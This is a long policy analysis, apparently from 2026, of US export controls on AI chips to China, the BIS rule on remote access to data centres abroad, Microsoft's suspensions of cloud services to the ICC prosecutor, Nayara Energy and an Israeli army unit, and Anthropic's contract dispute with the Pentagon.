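The president also announced the H200 sales before the departments reviewed the licence applications. His officials can recommend a refusal and investigate evasion, but he can overrule their recommendations in exchange for something he wants from China.

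### Denial or managed sale

Supporters of refusing chips to China argue that it finds computing power harder to obtain than the other things advanced AI needs, so the policy should preserve an American lead. China does have a shortage. By the end of October 2026, sellers there were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for an eight-chip H200 server, three times the price a year earlier.

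ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, which were not designed for large data centres. The orders were worth over $35 billion at list price. The card is legal to export and performs much like the one whose orders Beijing had told companies to cancel in 2025. One source told Reuters that Nvidia had warned it might supply only 5 to 10 per cent of what customers had asked for (The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*).

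Smuggling weakens efforts to deny China chips, but there is no reliable public count of how many get through. Megaspeed bought $4 billion worth of chips, but investigators have not said how many, if any, went to China. Sellers in mainland China were offering servers with banned Blackwell chips for more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million) each, so some supply exists, but the high price suggests that it falls short of demand.

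Some Chinese models are close to the best closed ones, but this may not show that China can do without American chips. Researchers have found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models which suggest that their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. If so, chips are getting past the controls. Chinese companies also get roughly 30 per cent of their AI computing power from data centres abroad, as Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research estimates in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*.

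It is hard to argue that Nvidia needs Chinese sales to pay for its next chips, because its total revenue doubled in a year with China contributing very little. China provided 26 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2021, but the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to October 2026 made up about 2 per cent of the company's revenue for that quarter. The other financial argument for managed sale is government revenue. A 25 per cent duty on all of those Hopper sales would have raised about $600 million for the US government.

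The other argument is that if Chinese developers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei will find it harder to win them over, and the United States will be able to withhold chips they depend on later. Kessler said in January 2026 that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang had long warned that a ban would hand the market to Chinese competitors.

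This would work best if each H200 took a sale away from Huawei. That is doubtful for now because Huawei's capacity is limited. It reportedly aims to make 600,000 of its top chip in 2026, which only equals the number of H200s said to be waiting in Hong Kong. While Chinese demand exceeds supply by so much, Huawei can probably sell whatever it makes, and imported H200s would mostly add to China's computing power.

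Beijing has acted on the same argument. It rations H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and reserves much of the work of running models for Chinese suppliers. That keeps a market open for Huawei whether or not the United States allows sales, but it leaves Chinese AI companies with less computing power in 2026 than they could have had.

In the short term, the evidence therefore favours denial over managed sale, provided the United States can limit smuggling and rentals. There is less evidence on managed sale because so few chips arrived. The case for it would be stronger if Huawei could make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, since an imported H200 would then be more likely to replace a Chinese chip.

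## Rented computing power: the US remote access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. Sigrid Wang estimates that Chinese companies get about 30 per cent of their AI computing power abroad, which suggests how much they relied on this. On 16 November BIS released an interim final rule to restrict the practice. Such a rule takes effect before the agency has considered public comments.

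### Why renting needed no licence

Export law covers goods, software and technology that move from one place or person to another. When an engineer in Beijing runs a job on a chip in Malaysia, the chip does not move. BIS advised in January 2009 that a company providing computing capacity in this way was not exporting anything to the user, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Cloud companies built their compliance systems around this advice.

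The advice mattered much more after the chip controls of October 2022. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* points out that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of such chips. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in early 2025, that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies.

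People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The estimate is a rough guide to the trade in AI computing, because some of that capacity is used for ordinary cloud work and Malaysian law has not required operators to identify their users.

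### The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

The Biden administration tried a much broader solution in its last days, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, then relaxed that requirement according to the destination. Eighteen close allies got the easiest terms, while many other countries faced limits on the number of chips they could receive. A customer outside the embargoed countries could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced chips. The rule also restricted exports of the parameters of the most advanced closed models.

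Companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Chip companies and allied governments had protested against the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) notes that BIS did not say what would replace the rule.

The unenforced text stayed in the regulations for 18 months. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) decided that the announcement was itself a "rule", which BIS should have submitted to Congress before it could formally take effect. Holland & Knight (2026), an American law firm, expected the decision to have little effect because the GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything.

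The November 2026 rule finally deleted the country tiers, the exemption for small orders and the control on model parameters. BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for AI chips and based its new restrictions on it.

### The control on data centres

The main provision of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A seller needs a licence for an advanced AI chip, or a server containing one, if it knows that the buyer's data centre gives or will give certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS will judge applications case by case.

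The threshold appears to cover all such customers together, so several Chinese companies with small contracts could push one operator over it. It also covers "linked data centers", separate sites that share work and resources as a single system, even if only a digital network connects them. An operator therefore cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings.

A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from unconnected operators. That would probably help it more with running finished models than with training a large one, because separate sites can answer different users' requests, while training a large model needs closely linked chips.

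BIS expects a company selling to a data centre to obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in China or another covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the seller must also consider whether a non-Chinese customer is acting as an intermediary by training models for a Chinese company or supplying it with models.

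BIS made one exception, for computing that a customer uses only to rank, filter or suggest products and content. This could help ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on such recommendations. But the seller has to report the arrangement to BIS, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) points out that the exception excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. A chip used to recommend videos could also be used to train a chatbot, so BIS would need good information from the operator to know whether a customer had kept to the terms.

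### Chips already abroad

The rule also restricts the use of chips that operators already have. Export law treats certain changes in how a controlled item is used abroad as a "transfer (in-country)", which can require a licence even if the item never moves. If a data centre in Malaysia replaces an Australian customer with a Chinese one and goes over the threshold, its operator now needs BIS's permission. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this applies even to an operator that had no part in the original export.

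Operators that were already renting a "significant" volume to Chinese companies before the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS did not define "significant" for this purpose, but lawyers assume it means 12,000,000 TPP.

BIS cannot cut off access as quickly as a cloud company can, because it cannot switch off a chip in Malaysia and has to make the operator act. Threatening to withhold future chips should work well on a company that plans to expand or needs to replace its equipment. It may work less well on an operator that has the chips it wants and a long contract with a Chinese tenant, although BIS could also put that operator on the Entity List.

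National Law Review notes that the new control does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore try to move its rentals from Malaysia to Virginia. That might suit American officials, since an American court or an emergency order could reach both the operator and the machines.

### How many chips reach the threshold

An H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,824 gives 758.3, so 759 H100s exceed the threshold. National Law Review uses a rating of 15,832 and gets 758. The difference comes from rounding. Its approximate ratings for other chips give these results:

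| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 759 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Few operators with a serious AI business in China are likely to stay below the threshold. Four racks would fit in one room, and 759 H100s draw roughly one megawatt with their servers and cooling. In May 2025, BIS told sellers to examine data centres more closely at about ten megawatts.

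The threshold is also very low compared with the clusters that train leading models. In 2024, Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 H100s, 21 times the threshold, and xAI opened a site in Memphis with 100,000, about 130 times the threshold.

Smaller clusters can still produce capable models given enough time. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100. At the same efficiency, a customer with just under 759 H800s could have trained V3 in about five months. V3 is now an old model, and developers also need computing power for experiments and for serving users, so the threshold would severely limit a company trying to keep up with the leaders in 2026. It leaves room for universities, start-ups and more specialised models.

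The AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders was more than twice as large as the new limit, but it applied to what a customer could buy in a year, not to how much computing power an operator could provide to Chinese companies at any one time, as the new limit does.

### Licences for five countries

The rule separately requires a licence for chips bound for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers there to be an unacceptable risk that someone will divert chips from these countries. When judging an application, it will consider the country's own export controls and how well the government cooperates with American investigators, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

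The seller must report monthly on exempt American-owned buyers, identifying the parties and their ultimate owners, the product and the number of chips. The exemption gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google an advantage over local operators, who have to wait for a licence. But the exemption applies only to the five-country requirement. WilmerHale stresses that the control on data centres has no exception for American companies, so an American-owned site in Singapore that rents too much capacity to Alibaba also needs a licence.

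The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warned that governments tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under US export law.

In the same document, BIS also made it harder for Chinese companies to get foreign factories to make chips they have designed themselves. Factories now have fewer ways to show that such a chip falls outside the controls, and some designers need American approval first. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers in Israel, which is not among the countries whose companies can qualify more easily.

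### Whether BIS has the power

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports, re-exports and transfers of items, but it does not mention remote access. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to that list and let BIS issue licences and impose penalties for it. The Senate has its own version, with sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House bill had not become law when BIS issued its rule.

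BIS pressed for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the authority. WilmerHale therefore says it is unclear whether BIS can impose every part of the rule without the bill. This is a fair point, but an agency may also support a law to remove doubt about a power it believes it already has.

BIS's case is strongest for new sales, because the chips are clearly subject to the EAR and BIS has long required licences based on what the buyer will do with an item. Its case is weaker when an operator abroad starts renting existing chips to a Chinese company, because BIS has to describe a change of customers as a transfer of the chip. Its case for the 90-day demand looks weakest. An operator that was already serving Chinese companies has not shipped or changed anything since the rule appeared, and WilmerHale notes that BIS did not say exactly which prohibition the required licence would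 lift.

In the introduction to the new rule, BIS claims that the October 2023 bar on chips "for an entity" headquartered in China always covered more than deliveries to Chinese companies. According to BIS, it also applied if a Chinese company was the real purchaser or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS told companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves.

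On this reading, the older control covers different cases from the new one. A data centre with 500 H100s that rents them all to one Chinese company is below the new threshold but fails the 50 per cent test. A data centre with 10,000 H100s that rents a tenth of them to Chinese companies passes the 50 per cent test but exceeds the threshold.

Some evidence supports BIS's account of the older control. The Straits Times reported that Nvidia required its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49 per cent of their business. Nvidia may have had other reasons, but the limit is consistent with a belief that a Chinese majority would be risky.

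There is more evidence on the other side. BIS never publicly withdrew its 2009 advice. In May 2025 it warned that training models for Chinese companies was a sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use, which would have been an odd way to describe a trade that was often already illegal. In June 2026 BIS said that genuine data centre operators did not have to stop using their chips "until further notice", as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports. It limited this assurance to activities consistent with the EAR, which left the status of Chinese rentals open. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past deals "contestable", and National Law Review mocks the idea that the new requirement had existed all along.

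Companies will find it hard to get a court to settle the question. The 2018 act exempts export controls from most of the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies, so an operator would probably have to argue that BIS had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. It would also be suing the agency that decides whether it gets more chips. A company that reports itself comes close to accepting BIS's reading of the older rule. Many will probably apply for licences or drop Chinese customers without going to court.

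Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). This is consistent with their dispute with the Commerce Department over Megaspeed.

### Malaysia and Singapore comply

Neither Malaysia nor Singapore challenged the US claim to regulate data centres in their territory. According to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, Johari, the Malaysian trade minister, planned to inform all 117 approved data centre projects of the requirements once Washington had explained them. He particularly wanted to know how the rule applied to services for third parties.

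A week later the ministry still had no details from operators about their Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at the Malaysian bank MBSB, said in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that most operators were bound by confidentiality agreements. Some rent out only space and power to tenants who bring their own chips. These operators may have little idea who ultimately uses the computing power, although the American rule relies on data centres being able to provide such information.

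Malaysia plans to make operators disclose how many controlled chips they import and how much electricity they use. But the government does not expect to put its data centre bill before parliament until 2027, so the law may come too late for the February deadline.

Malaysia has a lot to lose from a quarrel with Washington. Data centre and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. The bank CIMB calculated that the new rule could take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027. According to the Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, this is a worst case, in which data centres suffer six months of disruption and developers postpone a quarter of current construction. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, played down the danger, saying that Western cloud companies dominate the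 Malaysian market and mostly use their capacity themselves. His claim is hard to reconcile with the industry's estimate that half of all capacity serves China, and both are hard to check without customer records.

Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States contains an article on aligning with American export controls. An opposition member of parliament, Wan Ahmad Fayhsal Wan Ahmad Kamal, asked about the agreement and whether Malaysia would have to impose sanctions on China, its largest trading partner, if the United States did (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

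Singapore offered to help American officials with checks. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November that his government does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against businesses that use Singapore to get around them. He also said it knows exactly how data centres there use their advanced chips. According to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 figures, but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there. Most go straight from the factory to other countries, so Singapore can check the few that arrive much more easily than the many its companies buy for delivery elsewhere.

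In early December, the rule was still in the original form that Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) describes. Operators with Chinese customers had about ten weeks left to get a licence.

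## Cloud accounts suspended: the International Criminal Court, Nayara Energy and an Israeli army unit

A cloud provider can stop serving a customer within minutes, whereas BIS gave data centre operators 90 days to get licences for renting chips to Chinese companies. In 2025 three users of Microsoft's services lost access to them, one because of US sanctions, one because of EU sanctions and one because of Microsoft's own terms of service. They lost mainly email, office software and storage, but Microsoft sells AI services from the same cloud and can withdraw those in the same way.

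### The prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people accused of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States is not one of its 125 member states. On 6 February 2025 President Trump declared a national emergency over the court's efforts to prosecute Americans and citizens of allies such as Israel. This let him impose sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Treasury put the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, on its sanctions list the same day, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*. American companies then needed a licence to provide him with services.

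On 15 May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his email and bank accounts (Quell, 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*). He moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft (2025) confirmed the "disconnection of its sanctioned official" but said it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court. Both statements can be true, because the court was the customer and Khan was one of its users. Neither gives the date of the cut-off, which happened between February and mid-May.

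Microsoft has given inconsistent accounts of who disconnected Khan. In June 2025 it said that it had decided to suspend his account in consultation with the court (Satariano and Smialek (2025), *New York Times*). In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told a British parliamentary committee that the decision was the court's and "not Microsoft's". When a member of parliament suggested that Microsoft had had to follow the sanction, he replied "We did" and added that the court can switch its own users on and off (Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)). Microsoft later asked for a correction to this testimony (Bhyllabus l'énigme's *Dari Kotak Surel Jaksa ICC ke Desktop NixOS* (2026)). The same Indonesian blog post cites Dutch press reports that Microsoft had said the sanctions required it to end Khan's access.

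Whether Microsoft or the court closed Khan's account matters little, because neither would have had a reason to do so without the US sanctions. The US government sanctioned Khan without first giving him a hearing before a judge.

In an email published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025), a Microsoft lobbyist told a Dutch senator that Washington had first considered much broader sanctions. The lobbyist credited the Dutch government with helping to narrow them and said that Microsoft had also lobbied in Washington. The court as a whole could therefore remain a Microsoft customer.

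The Dutch government disapproved of the sanctions but told parliament that it recognised American jurisdiction over American companies. It also spoke to Dutch businesses to prevent "overcompliance", meaning doing more than the sanctions required (Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Bontenbal, Krul en Boswijk* (2025)).

### Sanctions on the whole court

In November 2025 it emerged that the court would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, open-source office software from a centre backed by the German government. By October 2026 the court had moved its office computers away from Microsoft software, according to Financial Express' *US imposes fresh sanctions on ICC* (2026). It set aside just over €1 million for 2027 to keep its information systems running, including the rest of the move away from American suppliers.

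The court had good reason to hurry. On 18 August 2026 the US Treasury added the court's president, Tomoko Akane, to the sanctions list (OFAC's *International Criminal Court-related Designations* (2026)). On 9 October the United States added the court itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was "crippling its ability to operate against us" (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026)).

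Yet the Treasury exempted much of what a cloud company sells. One general licence, which expires on 7 April 2027, lets American companies continue or wind down ordinary dealings such as rent, insurance and salaries. Another has no end date and covers internet services, business software, data storage and related cloud services. National Law Review points out that neither licence covers people who are individually on the sanctions list, so an American provider may host the court's files but may not provide services to its president.

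Peter Harrell, a visiting scholar at Georgetown University, reads the exemption as an attempt to avoid strengthening Europe's campaign for "digital sovereignty", and calls it a win for American technology companies, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026). His reading is plausible, because an immediate cut-off would have given customers a strong reason to switch to European cloud companies. But the exemption is a general licence, which the Treasury can withdraw, so the court cannot rely on it.

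Choosing a European supplier doesn't remove the risk either, because the United States can also sanction foreign companies that give technological support to a party on its sanctions list. ProcoliX, a Dutch cloud company, reportedly turned down new contracts with the court in September, before the new sanctions were announced. The evidence for this refusal is thin. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026) takes it from the Russian state news agency TASS, which cited an unnamed diplomat.

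People and organizations on the US sanctions list can ask the Treasury to remove them or sue in an American court. Three ICC judges were already suing to overturn the sanctions against them and the executive order behind those sanctions when the United States sanctioned the ICC itself (MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*).

### Nayara Energy's days without email

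Nayara Energy runs a large refinery in India and is partly owned by Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned it as part of a package against Russia's energy sector. Microsoft then suspended services to Nayara, and employees lost access to Outlook email and the messaging program Teams.

Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, which sent Microsoft notice on 28 July. Nayara complained that Microsoft was keeping it from its own data and from products it had already paid for (PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025)). In the meantime, it got email from Rediff, an Indian provider, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*.

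Microsoft restored the services just before the court was due to hear the case on 30 July. ThePrint dates the suspension to 28 July, which would mean it lasted about two days, but it may have lasted longer because Nayara had already prepared a lawsuit and found another email provider by the 28th. Nayara withdrew its petition, and the judge allowed it to return to court if Microsoft suspended the services again (Yadav (2025), in *Nayara Withdraws Lawsuit as Microsoft Restores Services*).

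The court therefore never decided whether Microsoft had to suspend the services. EU sanctions bind companies established in the EU and business done there. Nayara is Indian and had bought its services from Microsoft's Indian subsidiary. WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025) reports that Nayara blamed the suspension on Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. But Microsoft had a reason to be cautious, because the EU can punish its European subsidiaries. The quick restoration suggests that the sanctions did not clearly require a complete cut-off, though Microsoft may also have found a way to serve Nayara without involving its European companies.

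The EU sanctioned Nayara, but Microsoft decided how the sanctions would affect the company's email. Nayara's legal action worked within days, probably because it could sue Microsoft's Indian subsidiary in an Indian court. Khan was in a harder position because no Dutch judge could lift an American sanction.

Nayara's loss of email was less serious than having to reduce output at its refinery, which it did because it was running out of room to store fuel and shipowners wanted to end their contracts (Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025)). Using an Indian cloud provider would have prevented the loss of email but not the shipping problem.

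### Unit 8200's recordings

In the third case Microsoft acted without an order from any government. On 6 August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a vast scale in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced a new review by an outside law firm and said that its standard terms of service prohibit customers from storing data obtained through mass surveillance of civilians.

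On 25 September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith wrote that Microsoft, like every company, decides what to offer its customers. The decision covered some cloud storage and AI services. Israel kept Microsoft's cybersecurity services, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025).

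The cut-off came 50 days after the newspaper report. The unit appears to have moved the recordings out of a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands within days of the report, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud (an extract from *The Guardian* at the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). The unit therefore lost some convenience and some AI services in the suspension, but probably kept the recordings.

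The unit had no obvious way to appeal the suspension except through its contract and its government's influence on Microsoft. The people whose calls it had recorded had no part in the decision. In December 2025 a complaint to the Irish data protection authority accused Microsoft of having "obscured evidence of illegal data processing" (O'Carroll 2025, *Complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*). *Microsoft Took a Step Toward Human Rights Accountability* (2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, welcomed later changes at the company and urged Google and Amazon to take note.

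To enforce its own terms, a provider needs to know what its customers are doing. In its first review, Microsoft missed what journalists later found. A provider's terms can also lead to conflict with its own government, as happened to Anthropic in 2026 over military uses of its models.

### What a provider can switch off

The quickest way to refuse access is to suspend an account. Every time a user signs in, the provider's servers check who they are and what they may use. An administrator can set those servers to refuse one person, as happened to Khan, or everyone in an organisation. The files remain in the data centre, but the user cannot reach them. A customer with recent copies elsewhere can start again with another supplier, although rebuilding programs that depend on the old provider's services may take weeks.

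If the software runs on the customer's own machines, the supplier can stop sending updates. The software keeps working at first, but attackers keep finding flaws that the customer can no longer repair, and some programs stop working if they cannot renew their licence online. Milward told the Business and Trade Committee that Azure Local, a version of Microsoft's cloud, can run disconnected "over a period of time for certain types of workload".

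The provider may also control encryption keys. Cloud companies normally encrypt the data they store, so nobody can read it without the key. If the provider holds the only key, it can make the data useless to the customer, including any encrypted copies the customer has kept. Customers can avoid this by holding their own keys.

When the committee's chair asked how Britain could protect itself from American control of cloud services, Milward said one option was for customers to use their own encryption. A customer that holds its own keys can stop the provider from reading stored files, but the provider can still turn off the servers. AI models also usually have to process data in readable form, so the customer must release the key to the machine running the model.

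### What a local operator changes

"Sovereign cloud" is a sales term for several arrangements. In the weakest, an American company keeps customers' data in Europe and puts Europeans on the board of the subsidiary that runs the data centre. In another, a local company runs American software in its own buildings. Bleu, owned by the French companies Orange and Capgemini, does this with Microsoft's software, and SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud was set up to do the same in Germany. In a third, the operator uses mainly open-source software, which anyone may copy and change.

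| Action by an American supplier | American company's data centre in Europe | Local company with American software | Local company with open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | Possible | Prevented if the local company alone controls sign-in | Prevented |
| Withhold encryption keys | Possible unless the customer holds them | Prevented if the local company or customer holds them | Prevented |
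| Stop updates | Possible | Possible | Prevented for open-source parts |
| Refuse new AI chips | Possible | Possible | Possible |

A locally operated service would have protected Khan's account from a direct order to Microsoft, but not from a local company that feared American sanctions, as ProcoliX reportedly did. A European sovereign cloud would have been worse for Nayara than an American one, because EU sanctions would clearly have bound its operator. Unit 8200 could have avoided Microsoft's terms by using its own data centre, but any outside supplier could have set similar terms. A sovereign cloud moves the power to refuse service from one company and government to another, so it helps only customers who trust the new company and government more.

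### Europe's response

At the end of April 2025, two weeks before the report about Khan's email, Microsoft promised to contest in court any government order to "suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe" (Fortune). The Stack's *Rattled Microsoft promises EU cloud contingency plans* reports that Microsoft would also keep copies of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use to keep services running if a court forced Microsoft to stop.

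Microsoft's promise to litigate covers an order to shut down European operations, so it would not necessarily help one person on a sanctions list. Microsoft would also have to obey the order while challenging it in court, unless a judge suspended it. The spare copy of the code is more useful because it could help partners keep the software secure, but they would also need engineers who know how to maintain it.

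Governments have their own legal tool, the EU blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with foreign sanctions that the EU has listed. The ICC's registrar and the Belgian government want the EU to apply it to the sanctions on the court. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called it the "nuclear option" but said in October 2026 that his government had talked to the European Commission about how to activate it quickly. IO+'s *New U.S. sanctions against the ICC threaten European sovereignty* (2026) questions whether it would do much to protect a bank such as ING, which could face American fines running into billions. Microsoft's European subsidiaries would be in a similar position, because the EU would forbid them to comply with sanctions that the US required them to follow.

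The European Commission's longer-term plan is to build more capacity and change what public bodies buy. In April 2025 it announced plans for a Cloud and AI Development Act, aiming to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. It also wanted a common policy on public cloud purchases. In October 2025 it opened a tender worth up to €180 million to supply EU institutions with cloud services, and scored bidders partly on their exposure to foreign law. Purchasing rules can create customers for European providers, but capacity targets alone do less for independence because American companies can also build data centres in Europe.

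Some governments are also changing their software. The Dutch are developing a desktop system called DAWO, based on the open-source operating system NixOS, and eight municipalities are testing it, according to Bhyllabus l'énigme. In July 2025 the Dutch government warned parliament that reducing such dependence takes "years".

### Is the dependence tolerable?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have about 70 per cent of Europe's cloud market. At the hearing, Milward told the committee's chair that technology is one of America's greatest exports and that cutting off an ally would make little sense. The chair reminded him that the United States had been threatening to invade Greenland. Charlie Maynard, a British member of parliament, later told Milward, referring to Khan's case, that "this could happen to us".

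The record so far partly supports each of them. None of the three cut-offs disabled a government, and Washington exempted cloud services even while trying to dismantle the court. But the sanctions also show that commercial interest does not protect everyone, and a short interruption can do harm. When a technical fault disrupted Microsoft's services for a day, at least 47 British health service trusts reported difficulties and some staff went back to pen and paper (Quinn, in *Worldwide Microsoft outage did not put NHS patients at risk, minister claims*). The minister responsible said over 90 per cent of the civil service used some Microsoft product.

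Full independence would be very expensive, and the Dutch government called it impossible, undesirable and unnecessary for Europe. A more defensible aim is to protect the services whose loss would do the most harm in the first few days. Email, documents and identity checks are good candidates because mature alternatives exist. The ICC's budget suggests that a single institution can replace them for a modest sum, though a national health service would pay much more because it has far more specialised software.

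AI computing is much harder to replace. Milward told the committee that chips are "very expensive and hard to find" and take a long time to arrive. His employer benefits if others give up trying, but figures from CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, support his claim. Its vice-president, Ben Richardson, told the same hearing that CoreWeave's unfilled orders had grown from $23 billion to $55 billion in one quarter. A European cloud company has to compete with such buyers for chips, and the best ones are American designs that are still subject to US export law.

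A European government that already owned a few thousand chips could keep running open-weight models on them during a dispute with Washington. This would maintain the AI services its hospitals and ministries rely on, though a few thousand chips would be too few to train a leading model.

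## Anthropic and the US government in 2026: a refused contract term and an export order

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, spent much of 2026 in dispute with its own government. In February it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon named it a supply-chain risk. In June the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign national to use Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched them off for everyone the same evening.

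### The contract term

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, used a special version, Claude Gov. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history, most of it undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms for the Pentagon's use of Claude always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but officials did not treat these limits as a danger. While the limits applied, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

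That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI would make possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

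The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not restrict the military more than the law does. This argument has some merit in a democracy, because voters can remove a government that misuses surveillance but have no say in who runs Anthropic. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, not just Anthropic's.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, also had a practical complaint. He told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time for permission to exceed one of the limits. Michael is the only source for this claim. If he is right, a commander could have lost time waiting for an answer.

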